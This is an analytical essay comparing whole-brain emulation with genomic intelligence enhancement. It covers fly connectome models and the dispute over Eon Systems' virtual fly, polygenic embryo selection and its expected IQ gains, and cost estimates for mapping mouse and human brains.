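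The benchmark will become more useful once the connectome of the same fish is finished. Modellers could then test how much knowing the wiring improves forecasts made from the recording alone.

A model can forecast neural activity well without being an emulation, because it can learn the usual patterns without learning what causes them. Simeon and colleagues' networks forecast a worm's neural activity without using its wiring.

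### Disturbing the model and the animal

A stricter test is to disturb a brain and its model in the same way and compare the results. If silencing a neuron stops a fly from feeding, silencing the same neuron in the model should stop simulated feeding.

Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, tested a model of this kind against existing knowledge of flies. Their model combined the wiring of a female fly's brain and nerve cord, about 172,000 cells, with the neuron equations and parameters used by Shiu and colleagues. They chose 15 pathways whose role earlier experiments had established, such as the one from sugar-sensing neurons to the feeding muscle, and wrote down in advance what would count as success for each.

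Every test was also run on a rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners. A pathway passed only if the signal reached its target in the real wiring but not in the rewired network, and the signal's effect met the criterion set in advance.

Seven of the 15 pathways passed. Pathways generally passed if they supplied at least about 2 percent of their target's input synapses. Some failures showed what the model was missing. In a living fly, a large neuron called the giant fibre triggers the fly's escape jump, and it connects to the jump muscle's motor neuron partly through gap junctions. The connectome shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two, and the signal did not get through until the researchers added an artificial connection in place of the gap junctions.

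Two of the passes are weaker than they look. They involve neurons that steer a walking fly, and the criterion required that activating them on one side increase the signals to the legs on that side. It did, but this turns the virtual fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. Setting criteria in advance stops researchers from adjusting them to fit the results, but the criteria can still be wrong.

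Researchers can also check whether activity inside the model looks normal, which might reveal problems that behaviour alone would not. In a living fly, a smell activates 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, which help the fly learn about odours. In Minnick and colleagues' model, it activated 68 percent. They brought the figure into a realistic range by reducing the output of one group of neurons to 15 percent of what the connectome implied.

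### The virtual fly of March 2026

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a start-up in San Francisco, released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walks towards slices of banana, stops to clean itself and then eats. An animation beside it shows the activity of its simulated brain. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote on X that Eon had uploaded a fruit fly, and the claim reached millions of people.

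Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical post from a few days later, is much more cautious. Eon had combined three existing models: a fly brain model by Shiu, who now works for the company; a visual system model by Lappalainen and colleagues; and NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a real fly.

The program repeats a short cycle. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects dust, the program activates the matching taste or touch neurons in the brain model. It runs the brain for 15 milliseconds and then reads the activity of a few neurons, most of them descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Two types control steering, another sets walking speed, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. The body then moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

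The wiring of the simulated brain came from a real fly, but Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each selected neuron affects the body. They also used controllers trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model might output a signal to walk forward, but a controller moved the six legs. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and about 15,000 neurons in its nerve cord turn their signals into movement. Eon's model left out the nerve cord. The company describes the visual activity in the video as somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

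Eon Systems' website gave a different impression, advertising the fly with the words "No hand-coded behaviors. No machine learning." It also said the brain model matched a real fly's neural responses with 91 percent accuracy. That figure comes from the 2024 paper by Shiu and colleagues, in which most tests checked whether a fly moved its proboscis. An earlier announcement, reposted by Human Progress as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, gave a figure of 95 percent for motor behaviour. According to Троицкий вариант, that number does not appear in the 2024 paper. Neither figure measures how well the virtual fly as a whole matches a real one.

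Critics objected mainly that the video could not show what the brain model contributed. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, an essay published about two weeks later, argues that the video would look much the same if a short script replaced the connectome and made the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk, because the body's controllers already produce these behaviours. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus, who co-wrote the visual system model, told The Transmitter in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected in this way might produce a walking fly. Shiu partly agreed, saying that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

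Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. The essay argues that, on this view, Shiu's brain model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. It proposes a much higher standard, under which an uploaded fly would respond to new situations as the original would, for as long as it ran. Its neurons would also show the activity seen in real flies, so results from experiments on the copy would hold for living animals.

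In its post, Eon accepts most of these limitations and calls the fly a research and demonstration platform. By mid-October 2026 the company had not published a peer-reviewed paper about the fly. Eon is drafting a framework for describing the fidelity of emulations, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community* calls for the field to agree on definitions and criteria for success.

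### Testing whether the wiring matters

Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington responded to Eon with *The digital sphinx*, in which a model based on the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* makes a virtual fly walk. The worm has no legs, and its wiring contains no information about how a fly walks. The team placed a network between the worm's neurons and the fly's legs and trained it to produce the right movements.

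Reviewers for the journal *eLife* agreed with the criticism of Eon but found a similar weakness in Brunton's work. Her team's paper said that a shuffled or random network would do as well as the worm's wiring, but the team had not checked this. One reviewer asked how anyone could have recognised the model as meaningless if its builders had used a fly brain instead.

Later in 2026, Minnick and colleagues put their fly model in the NeuroMechFly body and let it search for 32 odour sources in nine walled arenas. With the real wiring, it reached 95 percent of them. With the rewired network, it reached 18 percent, and a fly that repeated the same leg commands with its senses switched off reached 2 percent. This looked like strong evidence that the wiring itself produced the behaviour.

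Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system from the published description and reached a different conclusion. The system reduces the brain's response to an odour to a single number for how attractive the odour is. A hand-written rule uses this number to slow the legs on the side where the smell is stronger, which turns the fly towards the source. With the rule switched off, the fly reached 1.9 of the 32 sources, no better than a random walk. With the rule on but the number fixed at a positive value, a fly with the real wiring reached 23.5 sources and one with completely shuffled wiring reached 22.9.

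So the real wiring mattered in the rebuilt version only because it produced a suitable number. The rebuild was imperfect. Its intact fly reached 71 percent of the sources instead of 95 percent, and Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the description. But the published version relies on the same kind of rule, so the criticism probably applies to it too.

Muñoz Arias also used shuffled networks to test which details of the wiring matter for simpler behaviours. Sugar still activated the feeding neuron when he exchanged connections among neurons of the same type, but it had almost no effect when he kept every connection and shuffled the synapse counts. For this reflex, the model therefore needs the right connections between cell types and the right synapse counts, but not the exact partners of each cell. Such results help show how accurate a scan has to be for emulation.

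Muñoz Arias usually compared the real network with five shuffled ones at each level of shuffling. If the wiring made no difference, the real network would have the highest or lowest score of the six a third of the time. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence, so he relies most on results that appear at several levels and in two flies.

Neither of his flies could walk on six legs or stay upright in the air without engineered controllers. The wiring produced reflexes, rhythms in single legs and steering commands, but didn't coordinate them.

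### Testing a copy of one person

*Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*, a 2026 review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, proposes a "measurement-defined emulation scale" that grades brain models by how much of the brain researchers have measured (reported in The Brighter Side of News, *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*). A model of 86 billion neurons would rank low if its wiring came from coarse MRI scans, while a worm model based on measurements of individual neurons and synapses would rank higher.

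Such a scale would make it harder to present a large simulation as a nearly finished emulation. But it would still measure inputs, and a team could collect thorough data on a brain and then simulate it with the wrong equations.

Zhang and colleagues focus mainly on digital twins, models of a living person that researchers keep updating with new measurements. They expect these to combine detailed microscope maps of small regions, statistical estimates for larger areas and MRI scans of the whole brain. So far, researchers have done something similar only on a small scale. In 2025 one team updated a model of macaque brains in real time from electrodes on the brain's surface, and the model could distinguish waking from anaesthesia. Checking whether a model has a particular animal's memories would require much more.

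A copy of a person made after death would be even harder to check. Researchers can test a fly model by breeding thousands of similar flies and activating the same neuron in each. A person has no such substitutes, and the scan destroys the brain, so the copy can be compared only with data collected while the person was alive.

Researchers would also have to decide how closely the copy should match the person. Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard allows errors smaller than the brain's own noise. To apply it, researchers would need to know how much the person's behaviour varied, in rare and important choices as well as everyday ones.

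An emulation of a person could be tested on memories that the modellers could have found only in the scan. Before the scan, the person could record answers to thousands of private questions and leave them with someone outside the project, for comparison with the emulation's answers. Conversation alone would be a poor test, since a language model trained on a diary can imitate the diarist. The recorded answers would test memory and opinions, but not whether the emulation would grow and change as the person would have.

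Individual differences are hard to interpret even in flies. In Muñoz Arias's experiments, an approaching object made the male fly's network signal an escape jump, but never the female's. The cause could be sex, individual variation or the incomplete visual system in the female's map. With only one animal of each sex, he could not separate these explanations. A generic human emulation would avoid part of this problem, since researchers could compare it with many people instead of one.

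### Feedback compared with genomic enhancement

The LessWrong donor suggested that progress is easier to measure in emulation. This is true of the components, because a laboratory can find out within weeks whether a new microscope is faster or a tracing program makes fewer errors.

Researchers can also test the whole emulation method on small animals before large ones. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports that basic models already cover nearly all the neurons of the worm and the fruit fly. But a mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and the step from mouse to human is larger still. A perfect fly emulation would show that scanning, modelling and simulation can work together, but it wouldn't test whether the rules used to model human learning were correct.

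Benson-Tilsen objects in *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* that end-to-end tests cost too much and partial tests have no reference to be compared with. The second claim is too strong for small animals, since Minnick and colleagues compared 15 pathways with known behaviour and found specific faults.

His argument is more convincing for the human brain. Nobody knows how a particular synapse in the human cortex should change over a week of study, so a model of that change can't be checked. A few local errors can also disrupt a large part of a network. In Muñoz Arias's simulated female fly, smells left about 7,900 neurons firing indefinitely until he corrected the sign of one neuron and removed one misrepresented pathway. If a human emulation produced only abnormal activity like this, its builders might not be able to tell whether it had a few errors or millions.

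Genomic enhancement has a clearer early test. It relies on polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to predict part of the variation in a trait. Researchers can check a score by comparing its predictions with the test results of people whose data they did not use to build it. Benson-Tilsen cites a score that explains more than 12 percent of the variation in IQ. If a new score explained 20 percent, researchers would know it was better without having to use it to create a child.

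This test has limits too, because existing data can't show whether the predictions hold for the genomes in Benson-Tilsen's plan, which would score about 10 standard deviations above average. He calculates that only one person in a billion is even six standard deviations above average, so nobody alive could have such a genome. The score also doesn't measure whether researchers can make a healthy embryo from the chosen genome. That requires a cell with the right epigenomic state, the chemical marks that control which genes are active, and Benson-Tilsen calls this the main bottleneck.

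The final result is also slow because, as he acknowledges, the baby has to grow up. Tests in childhood could give an early indication, but it would take about 20 years to learn whether the child had become an unusually good researcher. An emulation could take the same tests on the day it first worked, and its builders could then correct an error, restart from a saved copy and try again.

For a donor deciding now, the polygenic score is more relevant evidence because it already predicts differences in human intelligence, while the available measures of emulation cover microscopes, software and fly reflexes.

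## How genomic intelligence enhancement works

Thousands of genetic variants each correlate very slightly with intelligence. To use them, researchers need a score that ranks genomes and a way to make a healthy child from a high-scoring one. Companies already sell the simplest version, in which parents choose among embryos, which probably adds a few IQ points. The versions that might add 50 points or more rely on techniques nobody has yet used to produce a human child.

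### Polygenic scores

Most of the variants in a polygenic score are SNPs, places where people's DNA differs by a single letter. Researchers compare the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people and estimate how much each variant raises or lowers the average result. The score of a new genome is then a weighted sum:

S = b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + ... + b_m x_m

Here x_i is the number of copies of variant i (0, 1 or 2) and b_i is its estimated effect.

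Geneticists measure a score's accuracy by R², the share of a trait's variance that the score predicts. The score that Benson-Tilsen cites in his overview explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ, so its correlation with IQ is √0.12, or about 0.35. People one standard deviation above average on this score would have an average IQ of about 105. Among people with identical scores, IQ would still have a standard deviation of 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

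Larger studies can improve a score only up to a limit. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, combines several studies and estimates that common SNPs together can explain at least 33 percent of the variance in existing intelligence tests, and perhaps 44 percent with better tests.

A polygenic score usually predicts differences between strangers better than differences between siblings. For example, a variant with no effect on the brain might be common in a region with good schools. People who carry it will do better on tests, so it will get a positive weight. But siblings mostly share a home and a region, so the variant will not predict which of them does better. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that researchers isolate the direct genetic effect by testing these scores on pairs of siblings. This test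 matters most for embryo selection, because the embryos are siblings.

Scores are also less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the original study's participants, most of whom were European (Live Science, *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*). One reason is that a SNP in the score often has no effect itself but tends to occur near a variant that does, and the two may occur together less often in another population.

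### Choosing the best embryo

In embryo selection, a clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. The parents then implant the embryo with the highest score. Compared with implanting one at random, the expected gain in IQ points is:

gain = E_n × √(R²/2) × 15

E_n is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. The formula halves the variance because one couple's embryos have only about half the genetic variance of the general population. The 15 converts standard deviations into IQ points.

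Selecting the best of ten embryos with a score that explains 12 percent of the variance gives an expected gain of about 5.7 IQ points (1.54 × √(0.12/2) × 15). If the score loses a third of its predictive power when comparing siblings, it explains 8 percent of the variance and the gain falls to 4.6 points.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated a larger gain of about 11.5 IQ points from selecting the best of ten embryos. They assumed that the predictable differences between one couple's embryos had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula corresponds to a score that explains half the variance in IQ. Even so, they expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

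Later estimates based on real scores are lower. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the average gain would be about 2.5 points with five embryos and 3 with ten. In *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, the geneticist Sasha Gusev puts the accuracy of an existing IQ score at 4.9 percent. He calculates that selecting among ten embryos with even the best score researchers could build from such studies would add only 6 points.

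| Share of IQ variance explained | Where the figure comes from | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% | an existing score, according to Gusev | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 5.9 points |
| 12% | the score in Benson-Tilsen's overview | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 |
| 19% | claimed by the company Nucleus Genomics | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 |
| 33% | Gwern's estimate for all common SNPs | 7.1 | 9.4 | 15.3 |
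| 50% | implied by Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

A typical cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields about five embryos, according to *Superbabies putting the pieces together*, and some will not lead to a birth. Choosing among more embryos has diminishing returns. With a genetic score that correlates with IQ at 0.4, going from one embryo to a hundred adds about 10 IQ points, and going from a hundred to a million adds only about 10 more.

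### What companies sell

Several US companies rank embryos by polygenic scores. *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (Stein, 2026) reports that Herasight offers predictions of height, longevity and IQ. In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics announced a set of models called Vitruvian and advertised a gain of 14 IQ points.

Those 14 points are the expected gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. The expected gain over an average embryo is half that, about 7 points, and falls to about 5 points with five embryos, according to Freedom Bunker, citing the company's white paper. Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry and reported that it accounts for 19 percent of the variance in cognitive ability between them. At that figure, the formula gives 7.1 points for the best of ten, so the company's arithmetic is right.

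The dispute is therefore about the 19 percent, which implies a larger gain than Gusev considers possible. Part of the disagreement may come from how Nucleus adjusted its results. It measured intelligence with a test of verbal and numerical reasoning, then corrected for the test's unreliability to estimate how well the genetic score predicts underlying ability. This is reasonable in principle, since parents care about ability and not one test result, but the estimate then depends on how unreliable the test is. Comparing siblings was the right method, but the company that ran the comparison also sells the score, so the result needs independent confirmation.

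Even if the figure is correct, the score is a poor guide to any single choice. If a score explained 19 percent of the variance in intelligence between siblings, the more intelligent of two siblings would have the higher score about 64 percent of the time. The National Advertising Division, an industry watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use polygenic screening because it is unproven.

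### Repeated selection

Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could greatly increase the effect of selection. In a method called iterated embryo selection, researchers would choose the best embryo, turn its cells into eggs and sperm, combine those with cells from other high-scoring embryos, and repeat. Each round would achieve what normally takes a human generation. The main technical obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. The median forecaster on the prediction site Metaculus expects the first birth from lab-made eggs or sperm in the 2030s, according to *Iterated embryo selection*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki.

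In *Methods for strong human germline engineering*, a technical survey from 2025, Benson-Tilsen prefers a shortcut called iterated meiotic selection, which skips the embryos. In meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, a cell with two copies of each chromosome swaps segments between the copies and divides into cells with one copy of each. Technicians would induce meiosis in stem cells, select the highest-scoring resulting cells, fuse them in pairs and repeat the process. Meiosis takes about three weeks, whereas making a sperm takes about three months and making an egg takes at least six months.

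He measures the power of each method in standard deviations of the score and assumes that the score correlates with IQ at 0.4. Each standard deviation of selection then adds 0.4 × 15 = 6 IQ points. He estimates that iterated meiotic selection could exceed 10 standard deviations, which would be more than 60 points.

### Choosing chromosomes

Each parent normally passes on a random half of their DNA. In chromosome selection, technicians would choose which chromosomes to combine in one cell. Benson-Tilsen estimates that picking the better of each parent's two copies of every chromosome would add about 20 IQ points.

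The gain is larger if technicians choose from chromosomes in eggs and sperm, because these have already swapped segments and some score higher than either of the parent's original copies. Each selected chromosome might be about one standard deviation better than average for that chromosome. One chromosome accounts for roughly 1/46 of the variance in the genome, so its standard deviation is 1/√46 of the whole. The 44 non-sex chromosomes would together add 44 × 1/√46, or 6.5 standard deviations, about 39 points. If each parent also replaced three weak chromosomes with the best from 23 donors, the estimate rises to 9.6 standard deviations, or 58 points.

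Benson-Tilsen first described the method in *Chromosome selection* (2022), where he called it speculation from a lay perspective. It now has some experimental support. In *High fidelity human chromosome transfer and elimination* (2025), Petris and colleagues moved a human chromosome into specialised "assembly" cells, modified it there and used it to replace its counterpart in other human cells, with little genetic damage. Building an embryo this way would mean repeating the transfer for many chromosomes. Sperm DNA is also very tightly packed, so its chromosomes would be hard to identify and extract.

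### Editing embryos, stem cells and adult brains

Gene editors such as CRISPR can change chosen variants directly, even to versions that neither parent has. But nearly every known variant changes IQ by less than half a point, so a gain of 50 points would require more than 100 edits and probably several hundred.

Editing a newly fertilised egg allows only one round of edits, because edits made after it divides would reach only some of the embryo's cells. Benson-Tilsen suggests that one round might make 10 or 20 changes, which could add at most 10 points at half a point each. With stem cells, technicians could edit, check the DNA for damage and edit again. At 20 edits every two weeks, 300 edits would take about seven months. Editing tools sometimes cut the wrong place, alter neighbouring letters or break chromosomes. Cells also accumulate mutations as they grow in a dish, and some of these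 mutations are linked to cancer.

Scientists could also try to edit genes in the brains of adults, who can consent and are already educated. But some of the genes involved affect the brain only before adulthood, and the periods when the brain learns most easily have passed. In his overview, Benson-Tilsen adds that the gene editors are hard to deliver and would miss many cells. His optimistic upper limit for adult editing is a gain of 2 to 3 standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points. Each edit would also have less effect than in an embryo, so the real gain could easily be close to zero.

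### Would the gain reach 50 points?

Benson-Tilsen's overview gives an argument for gains of 50 IQ points. Selection can produce a genome 10 standard deviations above average on the score. A score that explains 12 percent of the variance in IQ correlates with IQ at slightly more than 1/3, so the child's IQ should be at least 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points, above average.

The calculation is correct, but the result depends on how much of the correlation is causal. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that his estimates would fall proportionally if the correlation were weaker than he assumes. The next table compares his assumption with the 4.9 percent accuracy that Gusev reports.

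| Method | Standard deviations of selection | Gain if the correlation is 0.4 | Gain if the score explains 4.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 embryos | 1.1 | 6.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Chromosome selection from two parents | 6.5 | 39 | 22 |
| The same, with donor chromosomes | 9.6 | 58 | 32 |
| Iterated meiotic selection | 10 or more | 60 or more | 33 or more |

So score quality matters more than Benson-Tilsen suggests when he says that scores are not the bottleneck. A gain of 30 points would still be large, and scores are likely to improve before any of the stronger methods is ready.

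Uncertainty about which variants are causal is a bigger problem for editing than for selection. A study may show that one of about five neighbouring SNPs affects intelligence without showing which. Selection acts on the whole stretch of DNA, so it includes the causal SNP anyway. Editing one of the five at random would give, on average, only a fifth of the benefit of editing the causal one. Editing may also create combinations of variants that have never occurred naturally, whereas selection mostly reuses stretches of DNA that living people already carry.

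Variants that raise intelligence may have other effects. Benson-Tilsen discusses a general reason for concern, which he calls Algernon's law. If evolution could easily have made people more intelligent but didn't, the change probably had some drawback for survival or reproduction. That drawback may no longer matter, for example if it was a need for more food, but it could also be a disease.

Parents could use some of the selection to protect the child's health. If the scores are independent, 5 standard deviations of selection could all go to IQ for a gain of 30 points. Alternatively, 4 could go to IQ and √3 to each of three health traits, because 4² + 3 × (√3)² = 5². The child would gain 24 IQ points and, if the health scores correlate with their traits at 0.3, about half a standard deviation on each health trait. Parents could therefore offset known health risks while giving up fairly little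 of the IQ gain. But they could not select against side effects that studies have not measured, and strong selection would magnify those effects.

The scores also assume that each variant has the same effect regardless of the others, which may not hold in genomes unlike any that exist. This is less worrying for a 50-point gain, because the child of average parents would have an IQ of about 150. Roughly one person in 2,300 already reaches that level, although the child's polygenic score would be unprecedented. But in his overview, Benson-Tilsen aims for people 7 standard deviations above average, or an IQ of 205. That goal would need much stronger selection or exceptional parents, and it is far beyond the range that can be measured reliably. He expects severe physiological problems if intelligence is pushed too far and says that nobody knows where the limit is.

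Breeders already use polygenic scores in livestock and crops, so researchers could test strong selection on animals first. These tests could reveal general harm to health but would show little about human reasoning.

### The epigenetic bottleneck

A cell with the right DNA still needs the right epigenetic marks to grow into a healthy baby. Benson-Tilsen calls getting these marks right the main bottleneck. Sperm and eggs carry different sets of these chemical marks, and an embryo needs one of each. Cells can lose the marks as they grow in a dish, and iterated meiotic selection would also mix maternal and paternal segments in the same chromosome.

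Cloning shows the effects of wrong marks, because it puts a body cell's nucleus into an egg without first fully resetting it. The experiment that produced Dolly the sheep in the 1990s used 277 eggs. Only 29 grew into embryos that could be implanted, and only Dolly was born. In one study of cloned cattle, 42 percent of the calves died within 150 days of birth. In 2018, a Chinese team produced two apparently healthy macaques from fetal cells, but the two born from an adult's cells died within 30 hours.

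The risk is greatest when a method can produce live births but not healthy children. A higher birth rate would not show that a method was safe, since it might only mean that more damaged embryos survived. In 2006, mice conceived with laboratory-made sperm-like cells grew too large or too small and died within five months.

Progress has been much faster in mice than in people. In 2016 Hikabe and colleagues turned mouse stem cells into eggs and obtained apparently healthy, fertile offspring. They had to grow the eggs among ovary cells from mouse embryos, so the method would be hard to apply to humans. Benson-Tilsen reported in 2025 that researchers could make early precursors of human eggs but could not get them through the long growth phase in which an egg acquires its maternal marks. In 2024 another team induced more than 15 percent of its human stem cells to begin meiosis, but only about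 one in a thousand seemed to reach a later stage, and none completed meiosis.

Chromosome selection might avoid the problem by using chromosomes from natural sperm, eggs or very early embryos, which already have the right marks. The transfer would have to be quick and gentle enough to preserve them. Petris and colleagues showed that chromosomes can be moved with little damage to the DNA, but keeping the marks intact is a separate requirement.

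### Waiting for the child to grow up

Every method except adult editing requires waiting about 20 years after birth for a child to grow up, and usually several more years for them to become a researcher. A child from an embryo chosen in late 2026 would be born in 2027 and turn 20 in 2047, with an expected advantage of a few IQ points.

The stronger methods would take longer because they don't exist yet. Benson-Tilsen thinks they could plausibly become feasible within two decades. Before the first child is born, researchers would have to show in animals, probably including monkeys, that the offspring stay healthy as they age. A first child born in 2037 would turn 20 in 2057, and one born in 2045 would do so in 2065. More money could shorten the laboratory work, but not the 20 years after birth.

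## What each route would cost and who pays

Estimates of the cost of scanning and tracing a human brain range from about $4 billion to tens of trillions of dollars. They differ mainly because some include the cost of correcting the traced neurons by hand, while others leave it out or assume that software will make the corrections. Nobody has yet mapped even a whole mouse brain, so every figure for a human brain is an extrapolation.

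### The cost of a mouse connectome

Most estimates start from the Wellcome Trust's 2023 report on mapping a mouse brain with electron microscopes. According to Schons, the report's main figures are $200 million to $300 million for imaging and $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading. *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains* (Payne, 2024) also cites the report's estimate of $400 million a year for two years to align and segment the images. The total is about $8 billion to $22 billion, more than the Human Genome Project cost.

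Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading would take about 100,000 person-years. This works out at $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, a plausible cost for trained staff. But 100,000 person-years allows less than three hours for each of the mouse's 70 million neurons. Schons gives a current price of about $1,000 per rodent neuron for proofreading alone, which would come to $70 billion for a whole mouse brain. So the 2023 estimate does not look too high for the methods of the time.

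Schons now thinks researchers could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, thanks to expansion microscopy, protein barcodes and PATHFINDER. This is the optimistic end of his range, since in the same essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions. He puts subsequent ones in the tens of millions because the project would already own its microscopes. In December 2024 Payne, who works at the barcode developer E11 Bio, predicted that costs would fall at least 100-fold, which would bring the total to between $80 million and $220 million.

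Most of the saving has to come from proofreading. Payne expects expansion microscopy to cost a tenth as much as electron microscopy, so imaging would cost $20 million to $30 million. He also expects more efficient software to cut the cost of segmentation from $800 million to between $8 million and $80 million. Even at the low end of both ranges, a $100 million project would have only about $70 million left for proofreading. The Wellcome Trust's estimate for proofreading is 100 to 300 times as much.

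PATHFINDER could not save that much by itself. At its reported speed, a mouse brain would still need about 7 million hours of proofreading, which would cost roughly $250 million to $750 million at the $35 to $105 an hour implied by the Wellcome Trust's figures. Barcodes or better software would have to eliminate most of this work. Zanichelli and colleagues make the more modest claim that, for samples of about a cubic millimetre, recent software reduces the cost of proofreading to about the cost of imaging. If that were also true of a whole mouse brain scanned with electron microscopes, imaging and proofreading together would cost $400 million to $600 million.

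According to Payne, storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, ten times the price Schons suggests for the whole project. Software would therefore have to compress the images as the microscopes produced them.

Nobody has demonstrated the cheaper method on a whole brain. E11's pilot study covered part of a mouse's hippocampus, and Payne planned to increase the volume about tenfold each year for five years. Five tenfold increases would take a project from 0.005 cubic millimetres to the full 500. Each technique works on small samples, so the cost is likely to fall a lot, but $100 million is still a target.

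### Why the human estimates differ so much

A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). Multiplying the 2023 costs of imaging and proofreading a mouse brain by 2,400 gives $17 trillion to $51 trillion. Assuming a slightly larger human brain, of 1,400 cubic centimetres, gives about $20 trillion to $60 trillion, close to the $20 trillion to $59 trillion sometimes cited in discussions of emulation. At least 97 percent of this is proofreading. The estimate shows that manual proofreading is impossible at human scale, but it is little help in predicting what a project that avoided it would cost.

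| Basis of the estimate | Calculation | Cost | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 mouse costs scaled by volume | $7.2–21.3 billion × 2,400 | $17–51 trillion | alignment, segmentation, storage |
| Electron microscopy without proofreading (informal) | 190,000 scope-years at about $500,000 each | about $100 billion | proofreading, storage |
| Schons's extrapolation from a mouse | at least $100 million × 1,000 | about $100 billion | everything except the connectome |
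| Optimised expansion microscopy (informal) | 16,000 microscopes at up to $250,000 each | about $4 billion | proofreading, storage, tissue processing |

The electron microscopy estimate of $100 billion is probably too low at current prices. A suitable microscope costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and maintaining it for three to five years costs about as much again. Each microscope therefore costs from $200,000 to nearly $7 million per year of use, and 190,000 microscope-years would cost $40 billion to $1.3 trillion. Scaling up only the imaging part of the Wellcome Trust's mouse estimate gives $480 billion to $720 billion.

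Schons's figure is also about $100 billion, but this is a coincidence. He starts from the cost of a mouse connectome made with the newer methods, assumes that proofreading is almost fully automated, and multiplies by 1,000. Multiplying by the ratio of brain volumes instead would more than double his figure. He expects each later human connectome to cost tens of billions of dollars. These figures assume current prices for microscopes and storage, so they could fall.

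The $4 billion estimate covers 16,000 fast expansion microscopes, enough to finish the scan in a year. A four-year scan would need only 4,000 and cost up to $1 billion. But nobody has built this type of microscope yet, so the estimate is based on the price of the coarser ExA-SPIM, $175,000 to $250,000. A four-year scan with the standard confocal microscopes that the LICONN team used, at about $300,000 each, would need 225,000 instruments and cost nearly $70 billion. Most of the advantage over electron microscopy therefore depends on the faster optics.

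Preparing the tissue would add relatively little. Each of the brain's 1.2 million blocks would need 1.5 to 2.5 hours of hands-on work, or about 900 to 1,500 person-years in total. At $100,000 per person-year, that labor would cost up to $150 million, plus chemicals. Extra rounds of staining would add more, with four full rounds raising the $4 billion cost to $16 billion.

None of the scanning estimates includes the cost of correcting errors in the traced neurons. At PATHFINDER's reported speed, proofreading a human brain would take about 18 billion hours and cost $630 billion to $1.9 trillion at the rates implied by the Wellcome Trust's figures. A human connectome is affordable only if software does nearly all of this work.

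### The rest of the emulation budget

Cloud storage typically costs about $20 per terabyte per month, so storing the 20 exabytes of compressed images for a year would cost $4.8 billion. Buying the hardware would probably be cheaper, at perhaps $200 million to $1 billion. Without compression, a year of cloud storage would cost about $500 billion or more. Google Research considers a human connectome beyond existing technology because of the volume of data.

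An emulation that can learn would also need the rules of plasticity. Studying these in neurons grown in dishes would cost $30 to $100 per measurement by informal estimates, mostly for supplies and microscope time. A million measurements in a year would cost about $100 million, including equipment. A hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the cheapest scan. Simulating the molecules instead would cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, even with software that ran efficiently on graphics processors. That would be more expensive than the experiments even if each simulation replaced 100 of them.

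Researchers would also need to test their methods on animals first. Schons estimates that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish, would cost about $100 million. Zanichelli and colleagues, summarizing the report he led, put the cost in the low hundreds of millions. The zebrafish project that combined recordings with a scan of the same brain has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons estimates about $1 billion for a mouse emulation, but says it could easily cost ten times as much.

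These parts can be added up, provided that proofreading becomes almost free:

| Part | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fly or fish emulation | $0.1 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Mouse emulation | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Human scan with optimised expansion microscopy | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| Storing the images for a year | $0.2 billion | $4.8 billion |
| Experiments on plasticity | $0.1 billion | $10 billion |
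| Total | about $5 billion | about $41 billion |

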